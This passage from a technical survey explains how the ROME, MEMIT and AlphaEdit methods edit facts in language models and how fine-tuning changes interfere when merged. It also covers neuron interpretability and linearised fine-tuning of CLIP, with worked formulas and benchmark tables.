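The team then tested their hypothesis by applying ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, which matches the trace. They also tried fine-tuning the attention weights at layer 33, where attention had the largest effect. That edit taught the model to complete the training prompt with "Rome", but the model still described the Eiffel Tower as a symbol of France. After ROME, the model placed the tower across from St Peter's Basilica. ROME's formula does not depend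 on attention or transformers, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

### Which other facts an edit disturbs

The formula also gives the side effects of an edit within the layer. For any other key k, the output changes by

(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The first factor is the edit's residual, the difference between the new value and the old one. The second is the overlap between the two keys, weighted by the inverse of C. If both keys have length 1 and C is the identity matrix, this overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, and a key with an overlap of 0.1 receives 10% of the change. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome would then hardly affect a subject whose key is nearly at right angles to the tower's, but the Louvre would receive 60% of the change if its overlap were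 0.6.

Whether an edit stays local therefore depends on the geometry of the keys. The first-order approximation gave a similar answer for task vectors, where interference depended on the angle between the change and the gradients, but here the result is exact for the layer's output, whatever the size of the edit.

The weighting by C⁻¹ steers the edit away from directions that many stored keys share. Suppose keys have two coordinates, C is diagonal with entries 16 and 1, and the edited key is (0.8, 0.6). The output for a stored key at (1, 0), the direction most keys share, changes by 12.5% as much as the output for the edited key, compared with 80% if C were the identity. For a stored key at (0, 1), the figure rises from 60% to 150%. ROME keeps the total error over stored keys low, but it can do so by increasing the error for an unusual key that lies close to the edited one.

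The key does not protect other facts about the same subject. In a prompt that names the Eiffel Tower first, the model computes the key before it processes the words that ask for the tower's city or height. The overlap is therefore close to 1 for both questions, and almost the whole change is applied to both. Whether the model still gives the right height depends on v\*, and the penalty on "Eiffel Tower is a" protects it only partly. Meng and colleagues saw such failures and called them essence drift. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL once described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

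The formula also covers only the edited layer. Later layers are non-linear, so a 10% change in one layer's output may have no effect on the model's answer, or it may change the answer if another was almost as likely.

### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. MEMIT drops the requirement that every new pair fit exactly, and minimises the combined error instead:

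‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖².

The same subtraction as before gives the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁.

R contains the residuals of all the new facts. C₀ is K₀K₀ᵀ, which the team estimates as λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. λ, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the method protects old pairs against new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which is to preserve old pairs and memorise new ones. ROME requires the new pair to be memorised exactly, while MEMIT minimises the error on new pairs together with the error on old ones.

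For a single edit, the softer objective does not make the edit any more selective. The change to another key is then

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k) / (1 + k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*),

which is ROME's formula with a 1 added to the denominator. With unit keys and C₀ equal to 0.1 times the identity, the edited key gets 91% of the intended change and a key with an overlap of 0.6 gets 55%. Both effects have shrunk by the same proportion. The advantage comes with many edits, because MEMIT solves for all of them together and takes the overlaps among the new keys into account.

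MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers, which keeps the change to each one small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the state that layer 8 should produce for each subject. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer, since every edit alters the input to the layers above it.

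### Edits that avoid the preserved keys

MEMIT still has to balance adding new facts against preserving old ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys K₀, which they estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix P with the property PK₀ = 0. For the preserved keys this gives

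(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀ = V₀,

so the layer returns exactly the old values for them, however large Δ is. To construct P, the program finds the eigenvectors u of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero. For such a vector, uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = 0, which means that u is at right angles to every preserved key. These vectors span what Fang and colleagues call the null space of K₀. If the matrix Û has them as its columns, then P = ÛÛᵀ.

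With preservation taken care of, the method can concentrate on the new facts. It minimises the error on them, plus a penalty on the size of the change and another on disturbing the keys K_p of earlier edits. The solution is

Δ_AlphaEdit = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. P depends only on the preserved keys, so the program computes it once and can use it for every later edit.

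In the two-coordinate example, suppose (1, 0) is the only preserved key and (0.8, 0.6) is again the edited one. P keeps only the second coordinate, so the edit can use only the 0.6. The preserved key receives none of the change, but a fully successful edit gives 167% of it to a key at (0, 1), which the method was not told to preserve. If the edited key lay entirely within the preserved directions, P would reduce it to zero and no edit would be possible.

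The guarantee therefore holds for the keys in K₀ and requires a true null space. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and Fang and colleagues treat those below 0.01 as zero. This allows small changes that Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, call knowledge leakage.

### How researchers score an edit

Two sets of test questions dominate this work. Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, and each one asks for a false fact in place of a true one. False facts make a harder test, since the model starts out considering them unlikely. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and the test uses three kinds of prompt:

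- **Efficacy**, or rewrite score: for "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the edited model should give "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara".
- **Paraphrase score**, also called generalisation: the same should hold for a different wording, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- **Neighbourhood score**, the measure of locality: for "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in", the model should still prefer "Ankara".

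Each score is the percentage of prompts that pass. The neighbours are other subjects for which the old answer is true. Meng and colleagues chose them because they expected them to have similar internal representations and so be most likely to change by accident. The neighbourhood score therefore tests key overlap directly, but it is coarse, because a prompt would still pass if the probability of "Ankara" fell from 60% to 10%, as long as "Glasgow" stayed below 10%. The score also does not test other facts about Gazi University itself.

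ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older set of questions, and its edits insert true facts. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, and the rewording "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" The model's top answer has to be right, which is stricter than comparing two options. To test locality, the record includes a random unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. Meng and colleagues consider this a poor way to detect damage, because a randomly chosen fact is unlikely to be close to the edited one.

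### The original results

These are the CounterFact scores, in per cent, from the papers that introduced the three methods.

| Test | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit at a time, GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| 10,000 edits, GPT-J | No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
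| | ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT, all at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

In 2022, ROME's result was strong evidence for the view. Fine-tuning could also insert a fact, but it nearly halved the neighbourhood score, while ROME lowered it by less than three points. Generated text showed the same difference. When the physicist Pierre Curie's field was edited to medicine, two competing editing methods also changed the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine. With ROME, the model still described Millikan's field as it had before the edit.

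Each method failed in the setting its successor was designed for. After 10,000 consecutive ROME edits, GPT-J scored about 50% on all three measures, as it would by choosing between the two answers at random. MEMIT could handle 10,000 edits in one batch, but did poorly on Llama-3-8B when edits arrived in twenty batches. AlphaEdit coped with the batches, and Fang and colleagues report that the model kept its performance on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits. Its neighbourhood score still fell by more than 21 points, so the projection did not protect many of the closest neighbours.

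On ZsRE the same methods barely change the locality score, but the unedited models answer only a quarter to a third of the unrelated questions correctly, so they have few right answers to lose. ROME reached 99.8% efficacy on GPT-2 XL and left locality unchanged at 24.2%. AlphaEdit reached 94.5% efficacy on Llama-3-8B, and locality went from 31.9% to 32.6%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran AlphaEdit's released code with 2,000 edits on the three original models and came within about a point of the published efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. On Gemma-2-2B, however, efficacy reached only 45.3%. They suspect the cause is a normalisation step that this model applies after each MLP block. This step rescales the block's output, so the value added to the running sum differs from the one the formula writes.

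High scores don't require a method that treats layers as a memory. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, repeated MEMIT's test of 10,000 edits on GPT-J with LoRA. For each edit, they also trained on 15 copies of the prompt with random text in front and 20 unrelated facts that should stay the same. They scored 98.8% on efficacy, 93.6% on paraphrases and 72.0% on neighbours, about as good as MEMIT. When they dropped LoRA and trained only layers 3 to 5, which MEMIT also edits, the score on neighbours rose to 80.2%. The choice of layer may therefore help even when no formula computes the change. However, the LoRA version wrote more repetitive text, and its score for variety fell from 622 to 352, while MEMIT's stayed at 620.

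## The view that shared weights make changes interfere

On the first two views, changes stay local only if tasks use different features or facts have keys that barely overlap. The third view is that trained networks seldom meet these conditions, because pre-training favours features that help with many kinds of input and does not reserve weights for tasks defined later. On this view, changes normally interfere with each other, and what needs explaining is why the interference is often small.

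### Three sources of disturbance

Take two tasks, A and B, and an input x that belongs to A. Specialist A has the weights θ0 + τA, and the merged model has θ0 + τA + τB. The first-order approximation treats the output's sensitivity to each weight as fixed, but sensitivities change as the weights move. A second-order expansion takes this into account:

f(x; θ0 + τA + τB) ≈ f + τAᵀ∇f + τBᵀ∇f + ½τAᵀHτA + ½τBᵀHτB + τAᵀHτB.

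On the right, f, ∇f and H all refer to the base model's output on x. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the output's sensitivity to weight i rises per unit increase in weight j. If the entry is zero, the effect of changing one weight does not depend on the other, at least to this order.

The terms that contain only τA describe what specialist A already does. Subtracting them leaves three terms through which B's vector disturbs A's input:

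- The first-order leak, τBᵀ∇f, is the interference already present in the linearised model.
- B's own curvature term, ½τBᵀHτB, corrects the leak for the size of B's vector. It would be there even if nobody had fine-tuned on A.
- The interaction term, τAᵀHτB, depends on both vectors and disappears if either is missing.

With merge coefficients αA and αB, these terms grow in proportion to αB, αB² and αAαB. Weight disentanglement has to hold over a range of coefficients, so each term must be zero separately, even though the terms could cancel at one pair of values. The scaling also helps explain why small coefficients work well, since halving both coefficients halves the leak but cuts the other two terms to a quarter.

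### Two networks small enough to check by hand

A network with two weights, u and v, and output f = u·v·x gives 1 when u = v = x = 1. If fine-tuning on A raises u by 0.5 and fine-tuning on B raises v by 0.5, either change alone gives 1.5. Adding both increases to the original output would give 2.0, but the actual output with both changes is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

Here both sensitivities are 1, and the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. The leak is 0.5, B's own curvature term is 0 and the interaction is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their sum, 0.75, is exactly how far B's change moves the output from specialist A's 1.5. If both steps are twice as large, the output is 2 × 2 = 4, while adding the two separate effects would give 3, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 1.

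The two changes, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), are orthogonal and alter different weights. They still interact because the network multiplies one weight by the other. Such products occur throughout a transformer, since each layer applies its weights to the results of earlier layers. Putting two tasks' changes in different layers therefore doesn't isolate them.

Linearising this network removes the interaction, but B's change still leaks into A's output. The linearised model gives 1.5 with A's change alone and 2.0 with both changes. This difference of 0.5 is twice the size of the removed interaction.

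Now give each task its own feature:

f = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂.

All four weights start at 1. Task A's inputs have x₂ = 0, and task B's have x₁ = 0. Fine-tuning on A cannot move u₂ or v₂, because the output is not sensitive to them when x₂ is zero. Suppose A raises its two weights to 1.5 and B raises its own to 3. On the input (1, 0), specialist A gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the merged model gives the same, however far B's weights move. Separation is exact even though f is non-linear in its weights. (The linearised model would give specialist A an output of 2.0.)

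Linearity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for weight disentanglement, as the definition implies. In these examples, disentanglement depends on whether the tasks share features, which is the idea behind task-feature specialisation.

But real inputs rarely leave a feature at exactly zero. Suppose one of A's inputs has x₂ = 0.1. Specialist A gives 2.25 + 0.1 = 2.35, but the merged model gives 2.25 + 0.9 = 3.15. This slight overlap changes the output by about a third because B's weights moved a long way. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* points out that when tasks share a feature fully, both factors in that feature's contribution to the leak are generally non-zero, so only cancellation could prevent interference.

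### Why orthogonal task vectors can interfere

The leak depends on the direction of B's vector relative to the gradient, not on its angle to A's vector. The interaction term has H between the two vectors, so it can be nonzero even when their product τAᵀτB is zero. It would be a multiple of that product if H were a multiple of the identity matrix, but there is no reason to expect that.

In a single linear layer, which has no curvature, whether orthogonality prevents interference depends on the inputs. The changes τA = (1, 1) and τB = (1, −1) to the weights of one output are orthogonal. On an input x they shift the output by τAᵀx and τBᵀx, and the average product of these shifts is τAᵀΣτB, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over a task's inputs. If the first input coordinate is usually four times as large as the second, Σ might be diagonal with entries 16 and 1. The average product is then 16 −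 1 = 15, so the two changes mostly push the output the same way. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that merging should make task vectors orthogonal with respect to Σ. This matches ordinary orthogonality only when Σ is proportional to the identity, meaning the inputs vary equally in every direction.

Measurements on CLIP also suggest that the angle between two task vectors is a poor predictor of interference. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) took specialists for six image tasks and, for each of the 30 ordered pairs (A, B), added 0.4 times B's task vector to specialist A. The cosine similarity of the two task vectors had a correlation of only 0.12 with the accuracy lost on A, compared with 0.75 for a forecast made from the gradients at specialist A.

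Some work on merging nevertheless treats orthogonality as the goal. Crisostomi measures interference by how closely the main directions of different tasks' weight changes line up, and a method that reduces this alignment reached up to 97% of the specialists' accuracy. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a derivation by Xiong and colleagues in which orthogonality is enough to close the gap between the merged model and the specialists. The network f = u·v·x is a counterexample unless the derivation also assumes something about the network or the loss. Making weight changes more orthogonal can still help in practice, because changes to the same weights tend to overshoot when they point the same way and cancel when they point in opposite ways.

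### Each task vector comes from its own path

Longer training makes task vectors larger, which increases all three terms. It also makes each vector depend more on where its own training went. With a step size η and an error L_A, fine-tuning on A for S steps produces

τA = −η[∇L_A(θ0) + ∇L_A(θ1) + … + ∇L_A(θ_{S−1})],

where θ1, θ2 and so on are the weights that A's training passes through. Only the first gradient comes from a point that both tasks share. B's training never visits the others, and the merged model ends up at weights that neither run has tried.

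The network f = u·v·x shows how changes to shared weights can interfere. Suppose tasks A and B both require an output of 4 at x = 1. Starting from u = v = 1, gradient descent with small steps raises both weights equally until u = v = 2, so each task vector is (1, 1). Adding both vectors to the starting weights gives u = v = 3 and an output of 9. If training on B had started from the weights fine-tuned on A, the error would already have been zero and the weights would not have changed. In this example, a merge coefficient of 0.5 happens to give exactly 4.

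Hidekel and Raviv tested how much A's path matters in CLIP by predicting how A's outputs would change when they added 0.2τB to specialist A. They made one prediction from the gradients at the base model and another from the gradients at specialist A. They compared each with the real change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match exactly. Over six sets of fine-tuned models, the average was 0.12 for the gradients at the base model and 0.95 for those at specialist A.

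The gradient at specialist A is approximately ∇f + HτA, so the two forecasts differ by the interaction term and any higher-order terms. The forecasts were about the same size but pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the difference between them must have been larger than the leak itself. A theory of interference based only on the base model's gradients therefore leaves out most of what happens in these models. But the practical damage was small at this coefficient, because only 1% of the labels changed.

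The forecast failed because of movement along specialist A's own task vector, not because of the distance between the base model and A. When the team took gradients at a point as far from A as the base model is, but in a random direction, the cosine was still 0.945. At a third specialist, it was 0.35.

This happened early in training. In runs of up to 2,000 steps, the predicted effect of B's vector had typically turned by 45° after about 16 steps and levelled off by step 50, when the weights had moved only a fifth of their eventual distance. Stopping early would therefore keep the task vectors short, but the base model's gradients would stay valid only if training stopped almost at once. In small tests on language models fine-tuned with LoRA, the base model's gradients gave better predictions, with cosines between 0.23 and 0.68 for the 410-million-weight model Pythia-410M.

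Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, isolated the interaction in language models. For each prompt, they added the next-token scores of two models, each with one task vector, and subtracted the base model's scores. For f = u·v·x, this gives 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.0. They then measured the merged model's distance from this prediction as a percentage of its distance from the base model. Because the prediction uses the actual outputs of each single-vector model, it already includes the leak and each vector's own curvature.

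On code prompts, with the vectors rescaled to a common length, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave these averages:

| Vectors added | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|
| Code and a random direction | 0.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 2.5 |
| Code and safety | 8.5 |
| Code and code, from two training runs | 9.3 |

The random direction may score low partly because it hardly changes the output. The last row reflects both overlap and the effect of moving twice as far in much the same direction. On mathematics prompts, the difference between the code–mathematics and code–safety pairs shrank from 6.0 points to 0.1. This can happen because ∇f and H depend on the input, so the same two vectors can interact on one kind of prompt and hardly at all on another.

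Percentages of this size don't guarantee that an interaction is harmless. Earlier work found that a merged model's internal features are close to a linear combination of the specialists' features, and called this *cross-task linearity*. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) traces functional interference to the small part of the features that the linear combination doesn't capture, and to the direction of that part rather than its size.

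### Do unrelated concepts share neurons?

How often two tasks share features depends on how networks represent concepts. The standard account in interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, has been superposition. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons represents each concept as a direction across several neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. As a result, one neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts.

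The smallest case has three concepts and two neurons, with the concepts' directions 120° apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. If an edit increases the next layer's response along the first direction by 1 unit, the response along each of the others falls by 0.5. No change to a linear readout can affect only one of the three concepts, because two neurons allow only two independent directions. With thousands of neurons the overlaps can be far smaller, but they don't disappear.

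If superposition is widespread, even unrelated tasks will share weights. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) applies this argument to task vectors, treating each as a mixture of underlying capabilities whose effects on behaviour overlap. The paper re-expresses the vectors with a sparse autoencoder before merging them, because making them orthogonal to one another would not separate the capabilities mixed within each. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that describes a vector using a few entries from a large dictionary.

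In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire directly challenged the standard answer in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image network. Part of that evidence was a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to read. Cammarata reports that no later layer reads that combination of neurons.

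The neurons in InceptionV1's last layer looked like arbitrary mixtures, which Cammarata attributes to faults in the architecture. In an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had several, but these neurons did not combine unrelated concepts.

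Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one concept. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still matter.

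Other work supports parts of this picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some had several.

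According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the post as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neither objection shows that superposition explains InceptionV1, but both are reasons to doubt that the findings of a preliminary audit extend to whole networks.

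Two inputs can also share neurons even when each uses only a fraction of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold. If two inputs used neurons independently, about a fifth of the neurons the largest model needed for one input would also be needed for the other. The falling share is consistent with the finding that larger models keep tasks better separated.

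More important for editing, a neuron can be easy to understand and still be shared. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is clear, but changing it to rename the tool would also affect the answer about the Gospel.

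Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits poorly with the view that each fact has its own small set of weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. Fine-tuning for two different tasks could therefore change how the model uses the same neuron, even if that neuron has only one function.

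Both sides of the debate allow for interference, but they predict it in different places. Under superposition, it would spread across unrelated tasks, in a pattern that can't be predicted from what the tasks mean. If neurons mostly group related things, interference should be concentrated among tasks that draw on the same concepts. The measurements by Zhu and colleagues fit neither prediction neatly. Two vectors for the same task interacted most, as the second view predicts, but code interacted more with safety than with mathematics, even though most people would consider mathematics more closely related to code.

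## Does non-linear training cause the interference?

In the second-order expansion, one task's vector changes the network's output on another task's inputs through a first-order leak and two curvature terms. A linearised model has no curvature terms, so comparing it with the real network shows how much interference comes from non-linear training. If curvature were the main cause, linearised specialists would lose almost no performance when merged.

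Several researchers had suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves as if it were linear. In the first experiment of this kind, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested that idea with CLIP on the usual eight image tasks.

### Three ways to fine-tune and merge

The linearised model, f_lin(x; θ0 + τ) = f(x; θ0) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ0), is linear in the weight change τ but not in the input x, because f and its gradients still come from the full network. It can therefore still learn to tell car models apart. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared three procedures:

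- Ordinary fine-tuning trains the real network and uses the resulting vector τ in the real network.
- Linearising after training puts the same τ into f_lin.
- Linearised fine-tuning trains f_lin itself. This gives a different vector, τ_lin, which also goes into f_lin.

The network f = u·v·x shows how ordinary and linearised fine-tuning differ. In the earlier example, ordinary fine-tuning from u = v = 1 to an output of 4 gave τ = (1, 1). In the linearised model, that vector gives only 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Linearised fine-tuning instead reaches τ_lin = (1.5, 1.5), which gives 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4. In the real network, τ_lin would give 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so it is useful only in the linearised model.

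The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks, in per cent. For addition, the figure in brackets is normalised accuracy. For forgetting, lower accuracy is better because the team subtracted one task's vector to make the model forget that task. They kept at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, ordinary | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
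| Addition, linearised after training | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
| Addition, linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |
| Forgetting, ordinary | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Forgetting, linearised after training | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Forgetting, linearised fine-tuning | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

Linearising the specialists after training made them worse at their own tasks, so CLIP's fine-tuning was not close to linear. Merging also relied on the non-linear part of each change. Without that part, the merged model's accuracy on ViT-B/32 fell from 71.4% to 57.1%.

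The same linearised models nevertheless seemed to interfere less. They had higher normalised accuracy, forgot more, and had a low disentanglement error over a wider range of coefficients. The normalised accuracy is weak evidence, though. On ViT-B/32, the two addition figures imply that the linearised specialists averaged only about 70%, and the unedited base model reaches 69% of that with its 48.4%. Merging kept about 40% of the linearised specialists' improvement over the base model, compared with a little over half for ordinary fine-tuning. A low disentanglement error could also mean that the vectors changed few labels.

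Linearised fine-tuning removes most of this doubt. It produced single-task models that were nearly as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned ones on most tasks, and the disentanglement error stayed low. On ViT-B/32, merging these models kept about two-thirds of their gain from fine-tuning. Non-linear training therefore causes some of the interference, but not all of it, because merging still lost about a third of the gain without it.

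### Why larger models gain less

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that the advantage of linearised fine-tuning shrinks as models grow. This is clearest in normalised accuracy, where the gain falls from 8.9 points on ViT-B/32 to 6.0 on ViT-B/16 and 4.7 on ViT-L/14. However, ViT-B/16 gains the most in plain accuracy and the least in forgetting. They attribute the shrinking advantage to larger models changing each weight less, which makes their ordinary fine-tuning already closer to linear. The accuracy gaps between the three kinds of specialist also narrow with size, as expected if this explanation is right.

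Linearised fine-tuning may also gain fewer points on larger models because they have less interference to remove. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*. On ViT-B/32, the ordinary merged model was 19.3 points below its specialists, and linearised fine-tuning recovered 5.4 of those points. On ViT-L/14, it recovered 3.5 of 11.3 points, so its share of the shortfall recovered was 31%, compared with 28% on the smaller model.

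Linearisation also has drawbacks. Inference takes two to three times as long because the program has to compute a derivative alongside every operation, and training needs roughly twice the computation and memory. Specialists can also lose too much accuracy. On the closed-vocabulary vision transformer, linearised fine-tuning lowered the merged model's accuracy from 54.9% to 41.8%.

### What the kernel says about separation

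The neural tangent kernel k(x, x′), the product of the gradients on two inputs, describes everything that a linearised model learns. In f_lin the gradients never change. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds some multiple of the same gradients, one for each training example x_ν, and the final vector is

τ_lin = Σ_ν β_ν ∇f(x_ν; θ0),

where β_ν is the total weight that training gave to example ν. The effect on any input x is then

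τ_linᵀ∇f(x; θ0) = Σ_ν β_ν k(x_ν, x).

(This holds for plain gradient descent. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales the steps for each weight, so there it is an approximation.)

If the training examples are photographs of cars and x is a handwritten digit, this sum is the leak. It is zero if the kernel is zero between every car and every digit, or if the terms cancel. For example, if two car photographs each have a kernel value of 0.1 with the digit, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 give a sum of zero, while weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give a leak of 0.03.

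The kernel's eigenfunctions φ_ρ are the components in

k(x, x′) = Σ_ρ λ_ρ φ_ρ(x)φ_ρ(x′),

where the λ_ρ are positive numbers. As explained earlier, tasks cannot interfere if each uses only localised components, which are zero on the other tasks' inputs. To look for these in CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added up φ_ρ(x)² on each of 200 images per dataset. The total was larger on the task's own images, but that does not show that the components vanish elsewhere, so it cannot say how much leak remains.

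Localisation is not always necessary, because components can cancel each other out. It is necessary when no combination of the relevant components can cancel on a single task's inputs. In an example from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, the network is untrained and its inputs lie evenly round a ring. Its eigenfunctions are then sine and cosine waves, which extend round the whole ring and cannot cancel on any stretch of it. Such a network cannot do task arithmetic, which is consistent with networks that started from random weights failing at it.

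The theory also covers only the linearised model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP leaves the linear regime.

### Why linearity is not enough

A merged linearised model is disentangled only if each task's effect is zero on every other task's inputs:

τ_tᵀ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 for every x from a task other than t.

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, point out that linearised training does not enforce this condition. They tested CLIP specialists on tasks those models had not been trained on. The linearised car specialist kept only 72% of the base model's accuracy on the EuroSAT satellite images, and the linearised EuroSAT specialist kept 67% on traffic signs. Linearising did not help in these two cases, where ordinary specialists kept 73%, but it did in others. After training on house numbers, for example, the linearised model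 kept 79% of the base accuracy on EuroSAT, compared with 36% for the ordinary one.

The random-start experiment by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues is a starker example. Linearised ViT-B/32 specialists that started from random weights averaged 27.8% on their own tasks before merging and 3.8% after. They interfered with each other this much even though they were linear in their weights.

### Penalising the leak directly

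The most direct repair is to add the missing condition to the training objective. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, define the τ-Jacobian product of two tasks A and B as

½(‖τ_Aᵀ∇f(x_B; θ0)‖² + ‖τ_Bᵀ∇f(x_A; θ0)‖²),

averaged over the tasks' inputs. It is the mean squared leak in both directions. Among the pairs they illustrate, it was 4.1 for cars and handwritten digits and 10.1 for the two satellite-image tasks, which presumably share more features.

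Their method fine-tunes the linearised model on

L + λ Σ_t ‖(θ − θ0)ᵀ∇f(x_t; θ0)‖²,

where L is the usual error on the task being learned, the sum runs over the other tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, the program uses only one of the other tasks at each step and rotates through them. It needs example inputs from those tasks but no labels.

The penalty reduced the leak between the satellite tasks from 10.1 to 1.7. After adding all eight vectors on ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 74.3% for plain linearised fine-tuning to 84.5%, not far below the 87.8% that Yoshida and colleagues got by training one model on all the tasks together. The choice of merge coefficient also made almost no difference. If the vectors do not interfere, a merged model with a coefficient of 1 should perform each task as well as the model fine-tuned for it. With the penalty, a coefficient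 of 1 gave 84.2%. Ordinary vectors scored 70.4% at their best coefficient and 19.9% at 1.

Developers often do not know which tasks will come later. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained the eight specialists in sequence, applying the penalty only against earlier tasks, and still reached 83.6%. They also repaired an existing pair of linearised specialists, one for EuroSAT and one for house numbers. About 100 more training steps with the penalty brought the pair's merged model above 99% of specialist accuracy. But all these models remain linearised, so inference still takes more compute.

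### Training only some of the weights

Iurada and colleagues try to avoid both the linearised model and the need for other tasks' data. Their method, TaLoS (task-localised sparse fine-tuning), changes only the weights to which the model's output is least sensitive. The sensitivity of weight j is

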